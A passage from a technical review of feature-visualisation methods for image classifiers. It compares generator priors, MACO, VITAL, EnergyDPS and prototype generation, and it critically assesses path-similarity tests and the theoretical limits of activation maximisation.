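At any point the image can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways, compared with 154,587 for CaffeNet's full input. If $g$ is mostly noise that the generator cannot produce, the multiplication removes nearly all of it. The 2017 frequency scaling similarly slows changes in fine detail, but it still allows any image to be produced.

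Many of the resulting class images showed whole objects, such as a single table lamp in the centre. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that CaffeNet's last layer retains much overall structure, contrary to what three of them had suggested in 2014. They compared the images with the closest training photographs, measured in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign that the generator had copied any. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was.

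For hidden units, the generator's pictures often indicated the same feature as those from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which starts from average photographs and penalises roughness. The generator gave more realistic colours and textures, but it drew the faces of people and animals badly. For a unit that responds to faces, this prior can obscure the feature the researcher wants to see.

The generator also worked for some networks trained on other data. It produced clear pictures for an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. People had already labelled units in a hidden layer of that network by looking at the parts of photographs that activated them, and the synthetic images supported similar labels. One unit labelled as a detector of TV screens also responded to people on TV. The pictures were less sharp for a modified network that recognises 101 human activities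 in video.

Picture quality fell when the architecture changed to GoogLeNet and fell further with a 50-layer ResNet, although the ResNet was more accurate than GoogLeNet. A poor picture may therefore mean that the generator and the network are badly matched, so it is weak evidence of how well the network has learned a class.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Thomas Fel and co-authors, introduced MACO, a method that uses no generator. They had found that applying the 2017 recipe to a vision transformer produced images with far more high-frequency variation, on average, than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that frequency scaling stops working in very deep networks.

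Each wave in an image has a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO takes all the strengths from photographs and searches only for the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r \odot e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|\,\big]$$

Here $\varphi$ contains the phases of the waves, and $r$ contains their average strengths over a collection $D$ of photographs. Fel and his co-authors separated the two because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. For instance, an outline appears where the crests and slopes of many waves line up.

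The strengths make up half of the numbers that define an image, or about 131,000 per colour for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Although there are many of them, they are averages from photographs and, like the average image used in 2013, describe no object. Fixing all the strengths also fixes the norm of the image, as in the 2009 search.

MACO can still hide something about the unit. If the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, then apart from a constant factor it equals

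$$a(x) = \sum_f r_f \, |\hat{w}_f| \cos(\varphi_f - \theta_f)$$

where $|\hat{w}_f|$ and $\theta_f$ are the strength and phase of wave $f$ in the unit's weights. The best image has $\varphi_f = \theta_f$ for every wave, whatever the value of $|\hat{w}_f|$. The picture shows where each wave should fall, but not how much the unit depends on it. Something similar happens in the two-feature example if we fix the size of each feature at its average and let the search choose only the signs. The image then has a coarse feature of 8.0 and a fine feature of 0.09. The coarse one is about 90 times as large, yet contributes only 15 per cent of the logit.

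Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on class images for three networks. They measured how far each image lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. They also calculated the FID, which uses another network's features to compare a set of synthetic images with a set of photographs. Lower values of both measures mean greater similarity to photographs. They then ran six other classifiers on the images and recorded how often they predicted the intended label. Each cell gives MACO's result first and the 2017 recipe's second.

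| Network | Distance from photographs of the class | FID | Range of accuracy for six other classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 64–96 / 25–61 |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 48–84 / 25–62 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 82–97 / 20–64 |

This comparison leaves out learned generators because they would score well on similarity to photographs by construction. The same objection applies less strongly to MACO, since using natural wave strengths also makes an image more like a photograph. Tests on other classifiers give better evidence that MACO's images contain features that networks in general associate with the class.

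It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the wave strengths, because MACO also uses random noise and random crops that cover, on average, a quarter of the image, while the 2017 recipe used its own ten transformations. On FlexiViT, without any transformations, MACO's FID was 325, worse than the 2017 recipe's 313. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared the two searches more fairly, using the same crops and noise for both. MACO had the lower FID for four of five networks, so the fixed strengths do seem to help when the transformations are the same.

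The FlexiViT experiment also showed that the images closest to photographs did not activate the unit most. The full method reached an average logit of 5.1, compared with 11.7 without crops and noise.

Fel and colleagues then asked 174 people to predict a network's response. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and participants chose the copy they thought would activate an output unit more. MACO images raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 compared with no images. Images from the 2017 recipe did not improve the odds significantly. But the units stood for familiar things such as broccoli or a peacock, so someone who recognises broccoli in the synthetic image can look for the copy with more broccoli showing, even if the image misrepresents which features of broccoli the unit relies on.

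### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL drops the goal of maximum activation. Görgün and colleagues instead look for an image that causes the same spread of responses as real images do. For a class image, they take 50 random training photographs of the class and record the responses of every channel in several layers. They sort each channel's responses by size and average the sorted lists over the photographs. If $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest response to the synthetic image and $\bar{z}'_{(i)}$ the average $i$-th largest response to the photographs, the search minimises

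$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( z_{(i)} - \bar{z}'_{(i)} \big)^2$$

added up over channels and layers, together with small penalties on roughness and large pixel values.

Suppose a channel has four positions, and the averaged responses to the photographs are 5, 1, 0 and 0. If its responses to the synthetic image are 3, 0, 4 and 1, the program compares the 4 with the 5, the 3 with the 1, and the others with zeros. It matches responses by size rather than position, so the image need not copy any photograph's layout. The 3 is too high, however, so the search will reduce it. Extra ostrich heads, which usually raise the logit further under activation maximisation, count as an error under this rule unless the photographs also contain several.

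For a hidden unit, the references are patches of training photographs that activate it strongly. The program also weights each response by its calculated relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects beaks might contain grass, because birds often stand on it.

This method takes far more information from photographs than MACO does. It uses the full distribution of responses in each chosen layer, collected separately for every class or unit. In the standard version for class images, the loss does not include the output unit, so swapping the final weights of the "ambulance" and "tabby cat" units would not change the two pictures. The pictures would show how the earlier layers represent photographs of ambulances and cats, not what either output unit responds to.

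Görgün and colleagues also tried class images with relevance weights, which depend on the output unit. With these weights, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed mainly the cap. They describe this as a trade-off between images that people understand and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. They used the version without relevance weights for their main class results.

The table gives the FID, calculated with ResNet50's features, and the share of images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, labelled correctly from 1,000 options.

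| Network | FID, VITAL | FID, MACO | CLIP correct, VITAL (%) | CLIP correct, MACO (%) | CLIP correct, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 59 | 361 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 89 | 370 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 79 | 419 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 128 | 372 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 174 | 281 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 65.8 |

The low FID is unsurprising, because the search matches activations to those of photographs. CLIP was not used in the search, so its results are stronger evidence that the images resemble their classes. The MACO figures may understate that method's capability. In these tests, the networks under study recognised only 9 to 66 per cent of the MACO images made for them. Görgün and colleagues used smaller images than the original MACO experiments and a different optimiser, and for ResNet50 the share fell from 29 to 2 per cent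 when they increased only the resolution.

In the main study of VITAL, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL's images received far more high ratings than those of the competing methods. A program scored how similar the descriptions were to the correct labels, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods.

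Another 42 people did a prediction task like the one in the MACO study. For four output units, they were right 100 per cent of the time with VITAL, 93 per cent with MACO and 90 per cent with the 2017 parameterisation. For nine hidden units, the figures were 95, 89 and 87 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because Görgün and colleagues give no figure for people who saw no synthetic images. In a pilot for the MACO study, where the covers were placed in a way that made the task easier, people without any such images were right 83 per cent of the time.

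### EnergyDPS: drawing from a distribution of natural images

Because any constraint can be read as a prior, Zhou and colleagues argue that even a generic one biases the picture. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation and $R$ a penalty, finds the most probable image under the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

The penalty thus stands in for $p(x)$, with each image's probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$. If $R$ is total variation and $\lambda$ is 0.05, adding a black-and-white edge 100 pixels long makes an image about 150 times less probable under this distribution, although long edges are common in photographs.

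The mathematical point is correct, but their toy experiment adds little to it. They used points on a plane, grouped around four centres, and a penalty that rewarded points for being higher up. The search ended far from most of the points, as one would expect from a penalty unrelated to the data. The experiment does not show how much bias total variation or random shifts introduce in practice.

They would rather draw images from $q(x) \propto p(x) \exp(\beta s(x))$, the compromise between natural images and activation described in the first section. Their method, EnergyDPS, does this with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from static and removing noise in many steps. At each step $i$, the program estimates the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ and pushes it towards a higher activation:

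$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i \, \beta \, \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $x'_{i-1}$ is the diffusion model's ordinary next step and $\zeta_i$ is a step size. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version would draw exactly from $q$. That version needs a correction that is generally impossible to calculate, so EnergyDPS approximates it. All of the method's information about photographs comes from the diffusion model, which was trained on ImageNet in the main experiments.

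Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 sparse features from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. Four people and two language models looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had produced them, described what the pictures had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. All six gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO, but the size of the gap varied greatly among the people. One averaged 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another averaged 3.57 and 1.02. It is unclear whether the comparison used MACO as published, because Zhou and colleagues describe it as a method that optimises pixels directly. The ratings also measured only how clear the shared concept was, not whether the feature detects it.

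Changing $\beta$ lets a researcher see what a feature responds to at different strengths, an advantage that does not depend on these ratings. For one feature, pictures with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, usually without a clear ball. At high activation, a tennis ball dominated, and a search for the maximum would probably have shown only the ball.

### Telling the network's contribution from the prior's

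We can test the objection that nobody can separate the two contributions by changing the network while keeping the prior fixed, and then doing the reverse. It helps that three of the four methods use the same information from photographs for every unit:

| Method | Information from photographs | Different for each unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, 2016 | The generator's weights and the ranges for its code | No |
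| MACO | Average strength of each wave | No |
| VITAL | Distributions of responses to chosen photographs or patches | Yes |
| EnergyDPS | The diffusion model's weights | No |

Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of CaffeNet, each on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a modified copy of every class. In the first version, the copied images were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. In the second, their colour channels were swapped, and in the third, they were blurred. The researchers used the same generator to synthesise images for units in all three networks. Units for the normal classes often gave coherent pictures with natural colours, while units for the modified classes gave cut-up, miscoloured or washed-out objects.

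They did something similar with posture. Images synthesised for dog classes often showed patches of fur instead of a whole animal, and only 4 per cent of the training photographs for "Irish terrier" showed the dog in a standard pose. When they moved those standard-pose photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the images for the new unit showed a standing terrier. So the network influences whether the generator produces a whole dog or only patches of fur.

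This is good evidence that a unit can override the prior, but the retraining made that unusually likely. A network that must distinguish normal tabby cats from cut-up ones has to learn how the parts fit together. Ordinary CaffeNet isn't trained on that task, and its units may respond almost equally whether or not the parts are in the right place. When a change to the image doesn't affect a unit's activation, the unit's term in the update rule from the 2019 survey is zero for that change, and only the $p(x)$ term matters. The coherent pictures for normal classes in the retrained networks therefore don't prove that ordinary CaffeNet has learned the same structure.

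Another of their experiments supports this doubt. They kept CaffeNet fixed and tried generators that reversed different layers. Those that reversed convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments, while those that reversed fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues explain that each number in a convolutional code describes a small area, so the search adjusts each area without any information about whether the picture should contain one robin or four. The explanation is plausible, but it means whether a whole object appears depends partly on the generator.

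Changing the prior also altered the results of the newer methods. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 photographs of other things to VITAL's reference images for ResNet50. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6 per cent to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent respectively. ResNet50 itself still recognised more than 99 per cent of them, so checking the images with that network would not reveal that the references were wrong.

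Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They acknowledge that a narrow prior can distort the pictures and that readers should interpret each explanation relative to the prior. Both scores were still higher than MACO's, although the features were selected at random and had no special connection to faces. High scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that a picture represents its feature correctly.

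A researcher can often test directly whether a feature of a finished image matters to the unit. In the lawn mower image from the first section, for example, one can replace the grass and measure the unit's activation again. A large drop means that the grass matters to the unit, even if the natural-image prior supplied it. This test works for MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS as well as for the generator, though a careless edit can itself alter the activation.

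Such edits cannot recover patterns that a prior has excluded from the image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, including one that exposes a misleading cue, may need wave strengths unlike those of photographs. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method may miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural. To find such patterns, a researcher has to run at least one search without the prior.

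## Does the network process a class image as it processes photographs?

An image can resemble photographs in appearance without resembling them in the activations it causes in the network, and the reverse is also possible. An adversarial example still looks like the original photograph, but the network's last layers respond as if it showed something else. The reverse happens with DeepInversion, a method that raises a class's logit while also matching statistics of the activations. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to five dog breeds, the images' activations in the layer before the logits fell among those of photographs of the right breeds, but the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in the images.

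The activations matter more to someone who wants to know how a network handles photographs. If a class image reaches a high logit through quite different intermediate units, it may show little about what those units do with a photograph.

### Path similarity

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose that a network has units for paws, ears and whiskers. Two photographs of cats should both activate many of these units, and so should a good class image for "cat". The pattern of activations that an image causes on the way to the output is its path. The path similarity of two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ in layer $l$ is

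$$s_l(x_i, x_j) = \rho\big(f_l(x_i),\, f_l(x_j)\big)$$

where $f_l(x)$ lists all the activations in the layer and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. This measure compares only the order of the activations. It is 1 if both images put the layer's neurons in the same order, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If no two activations are equal, then

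$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons and $d_k$ the difference between the two ranks of neuron $k$. For example, suppose one image causes activations of 9, 4, 3, 1 and 0 in five neurons, and another causes 5, 6, 2, 1 and 0. The first two neurons swap ranks and the others keep theirs, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

A correlation like this means little without something to compare it with, so Geirhos and colleagues use two reference levels. The upper one is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, which is as much as they expect of a good class image. The lower one is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. They rescale the class image's similarity so that the lower level becomes 0 and the upper level becomes 1:

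$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{class image}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

If the reference levels are 0.40 and 0.50, a class image with a similarity of 0.42 to photographs of its class scores 0.2.

### The test on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues tested output units of Inception-V1, because an output unit's label determines which photographs to compare with its class image. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. They estimated that comparing all 1,000 classes would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, made ten class images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They made the images with Lucent, a public implementation of the 2017 recipe, and excluded photographs that the network mislabelled.

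In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the normalised similarity was close to 0, meaning that a class image's activations resembled those of photographs of its own class about as much as the activations of photographs of unrelated things did. In the last third, the similarity rose. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which take the sizes of the activations into account, led to the same conclusion.

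Similarity should rise somewhat near the end of the network, because the search raises the class's logit, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues would also accept low similarity in the early layers, where units respond to edges and textures. But they expect a good class image to produce activations similar to those for photographs in the middle and later layers, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe as responding to parts of objects and to more complex things. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how a network processes photographs.

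The class images might score low because they are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the reference levels with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which classifiers are typically 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate. NINCO contains only things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same kind of thing were still much more similar to each other than the class images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the low scores. However, the control compares unfamiliar photographs with one another and not with ImageNet photographs, so it does not show how much the network's processing of unfamiliar things differs from its processing of familiar ones.

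A normalised score of 0 also doesn't mean that a class image lacks features of its class. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) compared photographs with the average activations of a class in another classifier, ResNet-18. Averaged over all layers, the similarity was 0.50 for photographs of that class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. Most of the similarity therefore isn't specific to the class. It presumably comes from what almost all photographs share, such as backgrounds, lighting and large smooth areas. A class image of several ostrich heads on a plain field has ostrich features but lacks most of this shared content, and the two effects on its score could cancel out.

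The method is partly meant to leave out shared content, such as the clocks that are missing from the synthetic images for curve units. A more informative comparison would also measure how similar a class image is to photographs of other classes. If the ostrich image is more similar to photographs of ostriches than of lorries in a given layer, it carries some information about ostriches in that layer, however odd it is overall. Geirhos and colleagues do not report this comparison.

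The normalised scale is a problem in the early layers. The raw values in *Prototype Generation* lie close together through most of the network and separate strongly only near the end. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers in which the reference levels differed by less than 0.01. But in a layer where they differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the correlation still moves the normalised score by 0.5.

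A high score also does not prove that an image accurately shows what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its synthetic image shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The image would pass the test because the network would process it much like a photograph, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

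Even with these reservations, the test shows that researchers cannot infer from a high logit, or from a few recognisable ostrich heads, that the network processes the image as it processes a photograph of an ostrich.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow wrote their paper partly as a reply to an early version of *Don't trust your eyes*, which appeared in 2023. They argue that class images can follow natural paths if the search uses suitable constraints. They call their class images prototypes and make them as follows:

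1. Start with random pixel values. Adjust the pixels directly, without Fourier coordinates.
2. Change the image until all the logits are roughly equal, so that it favours no class.
3. Raise the target logit, minus a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. At each step, rescale the image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotate it by up to 180 degrees, and shift it by up to half its width and height.

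These transformations are far stronger than those of the 2017 recipe.

To test the prototypes, Tagade and Rumbelow picked 11 classes at random and averaged the activations of 100 photographs from each. They wanted a prototype's activations to be closer to this average than a photograph's are. They measured closeness in two ways, by Spearman correlation and by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between activations:

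$$D(x) = \sum_k \big| \bar{a}_k - a_k(x) \big|$$

Here $\bar{a}_k$ is the average activation of neuron $k$ over the photographs of the class. The L1 criterion requires the prototype's distance to be no larger than the average photograph's. The Spearman criterion, as formally stated, is stricter because it requires the prototype to be at least as similar to the average as every photograph of the class is.

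| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman similarity to the class average: prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers that met the Spearman criterion | 57% | 66% |
| Layers that met the L1 criterion | 82% | 67% |

For ResNet-18, these percentages correspond to 38 and 55 of 67 layers. Prototypes have a small advantage over photographs. On ResNet-18 it is 0.04, which is less than the paper's spread of 0.05 or 0.06 around each average.

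The contrast with the 2017 recipe is much larger. For three classes, Tagade and Rumbelow also give the similarity of class images made with Lucent on ResNet-18:

| Class | Prototype | Lucent image |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three Lucent images score below 0.41, the average for photographs of other classes. If these examples are typical, the low scores that Geirhos and colleagues found result largely from the recipe, not from activation maximisation itself. Tagade and Rumbelow blame the Fourier coordinates. But their procedure also differs from Lucent's in its penalty, transformations and preparation of the starting image, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

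### How independent of data is it?

Tagade and Rumbelow used training data to choose the transformations, although their paper's title includes the phrase "data independent interpretability". They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting, made a goldfish prototype with each, and kept the combination whose prototype produced activations in ResNet-18 most similar to the average for 100 goldfish photographs from the training set. The search itself uses no photographs, and relies on ImageNet only for the usual adjustment of the input to the dataset's average colours and contrast.

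This selection passes on very little information. A choice among 125 options carries at most seven bits, compared with the many thousands of numbers that MACO takes from photographs, and seven bits cannot convey what a flute looks like. Someone who reuses the published settings needs no photographs. Strictly speaking, though, the search still depends on data, because finding the settings this way required photographs.

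The selection also affects how we should read the results, because Tagade and Rumbelow chose the settings using the same measure on which they later reported success. Some of their evidence suggests that this mattered little. Goldfish were not among the 11 test classes. The paper describes no separate tuning for InceptionV1, and the prototypes' Spearman similarity was at least as high on that network. The five best combinations of settings used rotations ranging from 30 to 180 degrees but all scored between 0.560 and 0.564, so the choice among good settings hardly affects the score.

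### Closer to the average than a photograph

The comparison with an average is a more serious problem. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for half the photographs of a class, perhaps those that show a dog from the front, and 0 for the other half. The average is 5, and every photograph is 5 away from it. An image that causes an activation of exactly 5 has a distance of zero, so it would score better than every photograph by the L1 criterion, even though no photograph in the class causes that activation.

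Something similar applies to correlations. As a simplified illustration, suppose that a photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and a part peculiar to that photograph. Let the common part have a variance of 1 across neurons, and let the individual part be independent of it with a variance of $v$. If the average covers enough photographs for their individual parts to cancel out, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a photograph and the average is

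$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v}}$$

With $v = 3$ this gives 0.50, the figure for photographs in ResNet-18. An image with $v = 2.43$, about a fifth less individual variation than a photograph, would reach 0.54, the figure for prototypes. A class image could easily have that much less variation, because it has no particular background and nobody standing in front of the object.

An image that the network processes like a photograph should score about as well as photographs do, so a higher score is a mild sign that the image is unusual. This doesn't invalidate the comparison with Lucent, because Lucent's images also have no particular background and still scored far lower.

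Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs rather than with an average, but a typical image also has an advantage in pairwise comparisons. In the illustration, two photographs have a correlation of $1/(1 + 3) = 0.25$ with each other, while the image with less individual variation has a correlation of 0.27 with each photograph.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a result of this kind. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and searches for

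$$\arg\max_x \; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \big\lVert f_l(\tau(x)) - f_l(\tau(x_0)) \big\rVert$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation that the program applies to both images. The second term keeps the activations in an early or middle layer $l$ close to those of the original photograph. In a pairwise test with Pearson correlation, ordinary synthetic images again scored low. The altered photographs scored higher than unaltered ones did with each other, which led to the name "supernatural images". They probably share more of what is common to the class, because the search has strengthened exactly that.

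Although the image started as a photograph, with $\lambda$ at zero it drifted towards something like an ordinary synthetic image, and its path similarity fell. With a very large $\lambda$, the image stayed close to photographs in the early layers but scored worse in the later ones. Intermediate values worked best.

### Evidence from 2025

In their 2025 study of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues compared class images with real photographs by their activations in the layer just before the logits, not by path similarity. They made images for the five dog breeds with several methods and plotted them alongside the photographs using t-SNE, which arranges points from a high-dimensional space on a plane. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Class images made with Fourier coordinates gathered at a single point away from all five, and the plot did not separate them by breed.

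Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the plot cannot show how far away that point is. But the networks' classifications are consistent with the plot. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3 per cent of its Fourier images to the intended class. The share was 15.5 per cent for DenseNet121, 60.1 per cent for ConvNeXt, and 17.0 and 25.3 per cent for the two vision transformers. Görgün and colleagues say that these images seem to contain irrelevant features that mislead the network.

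This result is worse than the one for Inception-V1, where similarity rose towards the end. Fourier settings that suit Inception-V1 may suit ResNet50 less well, since the networks differ. Regardless of the cause, a class image that the network assigns to a different class is poor evidence about the intended class, whatever it looks like.

VITAL's own images fell in the centres of the correct clusters, and ResNet50 labelled 99.9 per cent of them as intended. This is expected, because VITAL searches for images whose activations match those of photographs. Their central position again suggests that they are closer to the average than most photographs are.

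### What the maximum reveals about a unit

Better constraints may bring the paths of class images closer to those of photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that no such improvement can guarantee reliable predictions of how a unit will respond to other images. Their theorems treat a unit as a function $f$ from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal search that finds exactly which images activate the unit most and least, and reports both activations. A viewer then has to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$, using any rule.

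The viewer can ignore what the images show, guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, and never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the main theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that $f$ is a neural network or that it is the best possible fit to some set of training data.

The proof needs only two functions. Imagine an image with a single pixel of brightness $x$, and suppose that the search reports a lowest activation of 0 at $x = 0$ and a highest activation of 1 at $x = 1$. Both of these functions fit the report:

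- $f_1$ stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1.
- $f_2$ climbs steadily to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and then stays there.

At $x = 0.5$, the activation is 0 for $f_1$ and 1 for $f_2$. The viewer has the same information in both cases, so they must make the same guess, which is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions. They can't tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Neural networks can represent any function made of straight pieces like these, and training data can be chosen to make either function the best fit. The same argument works for images with many pixels.

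Stronger assumptions help only if they exclude one of the two functions. If the viewer knows that the activation never changes faster than the brightness, only the straight line $f(x) = x$ fits the report, and the prediction is exact. If the activation can change up to twice as fast as the brightness, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both possible. For convex functions, whose graphs never bulge upwards between two points, the guaranteed error is still at least a quarter of the range.

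A unit that computes a weighted sum of several pixels does not escape the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues limit each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, so the best image reveals only the signs of the weights, as with clipping. For instance, the functions

$$f_1 = 0.9\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = 0.1\,x_1 - 0.9\,x_2 + 0.9$$

both reach 1 at the image $(1, 0)$ and 0 at the image $(0, 1)$. For the image $(1, 1)$, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. With a fixed norm, the best images would be proportional to $(0.9, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.9)$, and the viewer could tell the functions apart. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint could make predictions about weighted sums more reliable.

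The theorems describe the worst case, showing that misleading functions exist among neural networks but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but they leave open how common such functions are in practice. The viewer in the theorems also must predict correctly for every possible image, including static, whereas most researchers want predictions only about photographs.

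Tagade and Rumbelow object that test sets have the same weakness, since two networks can agree on every photograph in a test set and still differ on some future input. They are right, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that their theorems extend to dataset examples. But if a classifier is right on 60 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen photographs, its accuracy on further photographs from the same source will almost certainly be within a percentage point of that. The image that activates a unit most gives no comparable estimate of how the unit responds to photographs in general.

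The theory suggests that units closer to a weighted sum should be easier to understand from their synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which another study had measured how well people could use such images. People tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search, with a correlation of −0.36 between the amount of change and people's performance. The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and another measure of the search path's straightness showed no relationship with performance. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

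They also found that someone who can alter a network can deceive viewers by making its synthetic images show almost anything, while its answers on photographs stay nearly the same.

### Two predictions about academic dress

Despite the theorems about the worst case, a class image may still lead to correct predictions about a particular network. Tagade and Rumbelow tested this with ResNet-18's prototypes for "academic gown" and "mortarboard", the flat square cap worn at graduations.

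The gown prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face. The researchers predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people, and collected 50 pictures of each group from the internet. The network correctly classified 72.5 per cent of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent of those of darker-skinned people. The average probability it gave to "academic gown" was 0.62 for the first group and 0.54 for the second.

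These reported figures cannot be quite right, since 72.5 per cent of 50 pictures is 36.25 pictures. Both percentages would be possible with 40 pictures in each group. Even with 50, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, or one time in ten counting only gaps in the predicted direction. Reliably detecting a true difference of 12.5 percentage points would take around 220 pictures per group. Tagade and Rumbelow say that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the training photographs, and the prediction may be correct, but this comparison does not establish it.

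The mortarboard prototype showed a much weaker face than the gown prototype. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the picture also contained a face. They made sure no gowns were visible in the pictures with faces.

| | Accuracy | Average probability of "mortarboard" | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
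| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

This is better evidence. The paper does not give the number of pictures, but with about 40 in each group, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 80 trials. The probability of "academic gown" also rose fivefold, as the prediction implies. However, pictures with and without a face differ in other ways. For example, a cap on someone's head usually takes up less of the picture than a cap photographed alone, which could also lower accuracy. Adding a face to a picture of a cap, or replacing a face with something else of the same size, would show whether the face itself lowers accuracy.

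It is also unclear how much the prototypes contributed. Anyone who knows that people tend to wear gowns and mortarboards together might have made the same prediction without seeing either image. The paper presents only these two predictions and does not report how many other prototypes the researchers examined or whether any were misleading. However, Tagade and Rumbelow did use photographs to check their predictions. This is close to what Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend on the conference poster for their paper, which is to use synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

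## Class images that look like photographs without an image prior

Most of the class images described so far resemble photographs only when the search uses information from photographs. Two papers report a resemblance with little or no such information. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, changed how the network was trained, then followed the gradient without any penalty, smoothing or random shifts. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept ordinary networks and changed how the search builds up the image.

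### Training against the worst small change

An ordinary classifier learns by minimising a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A robust classifier has to keep the loss low even after the most damaging small change to the photograph:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

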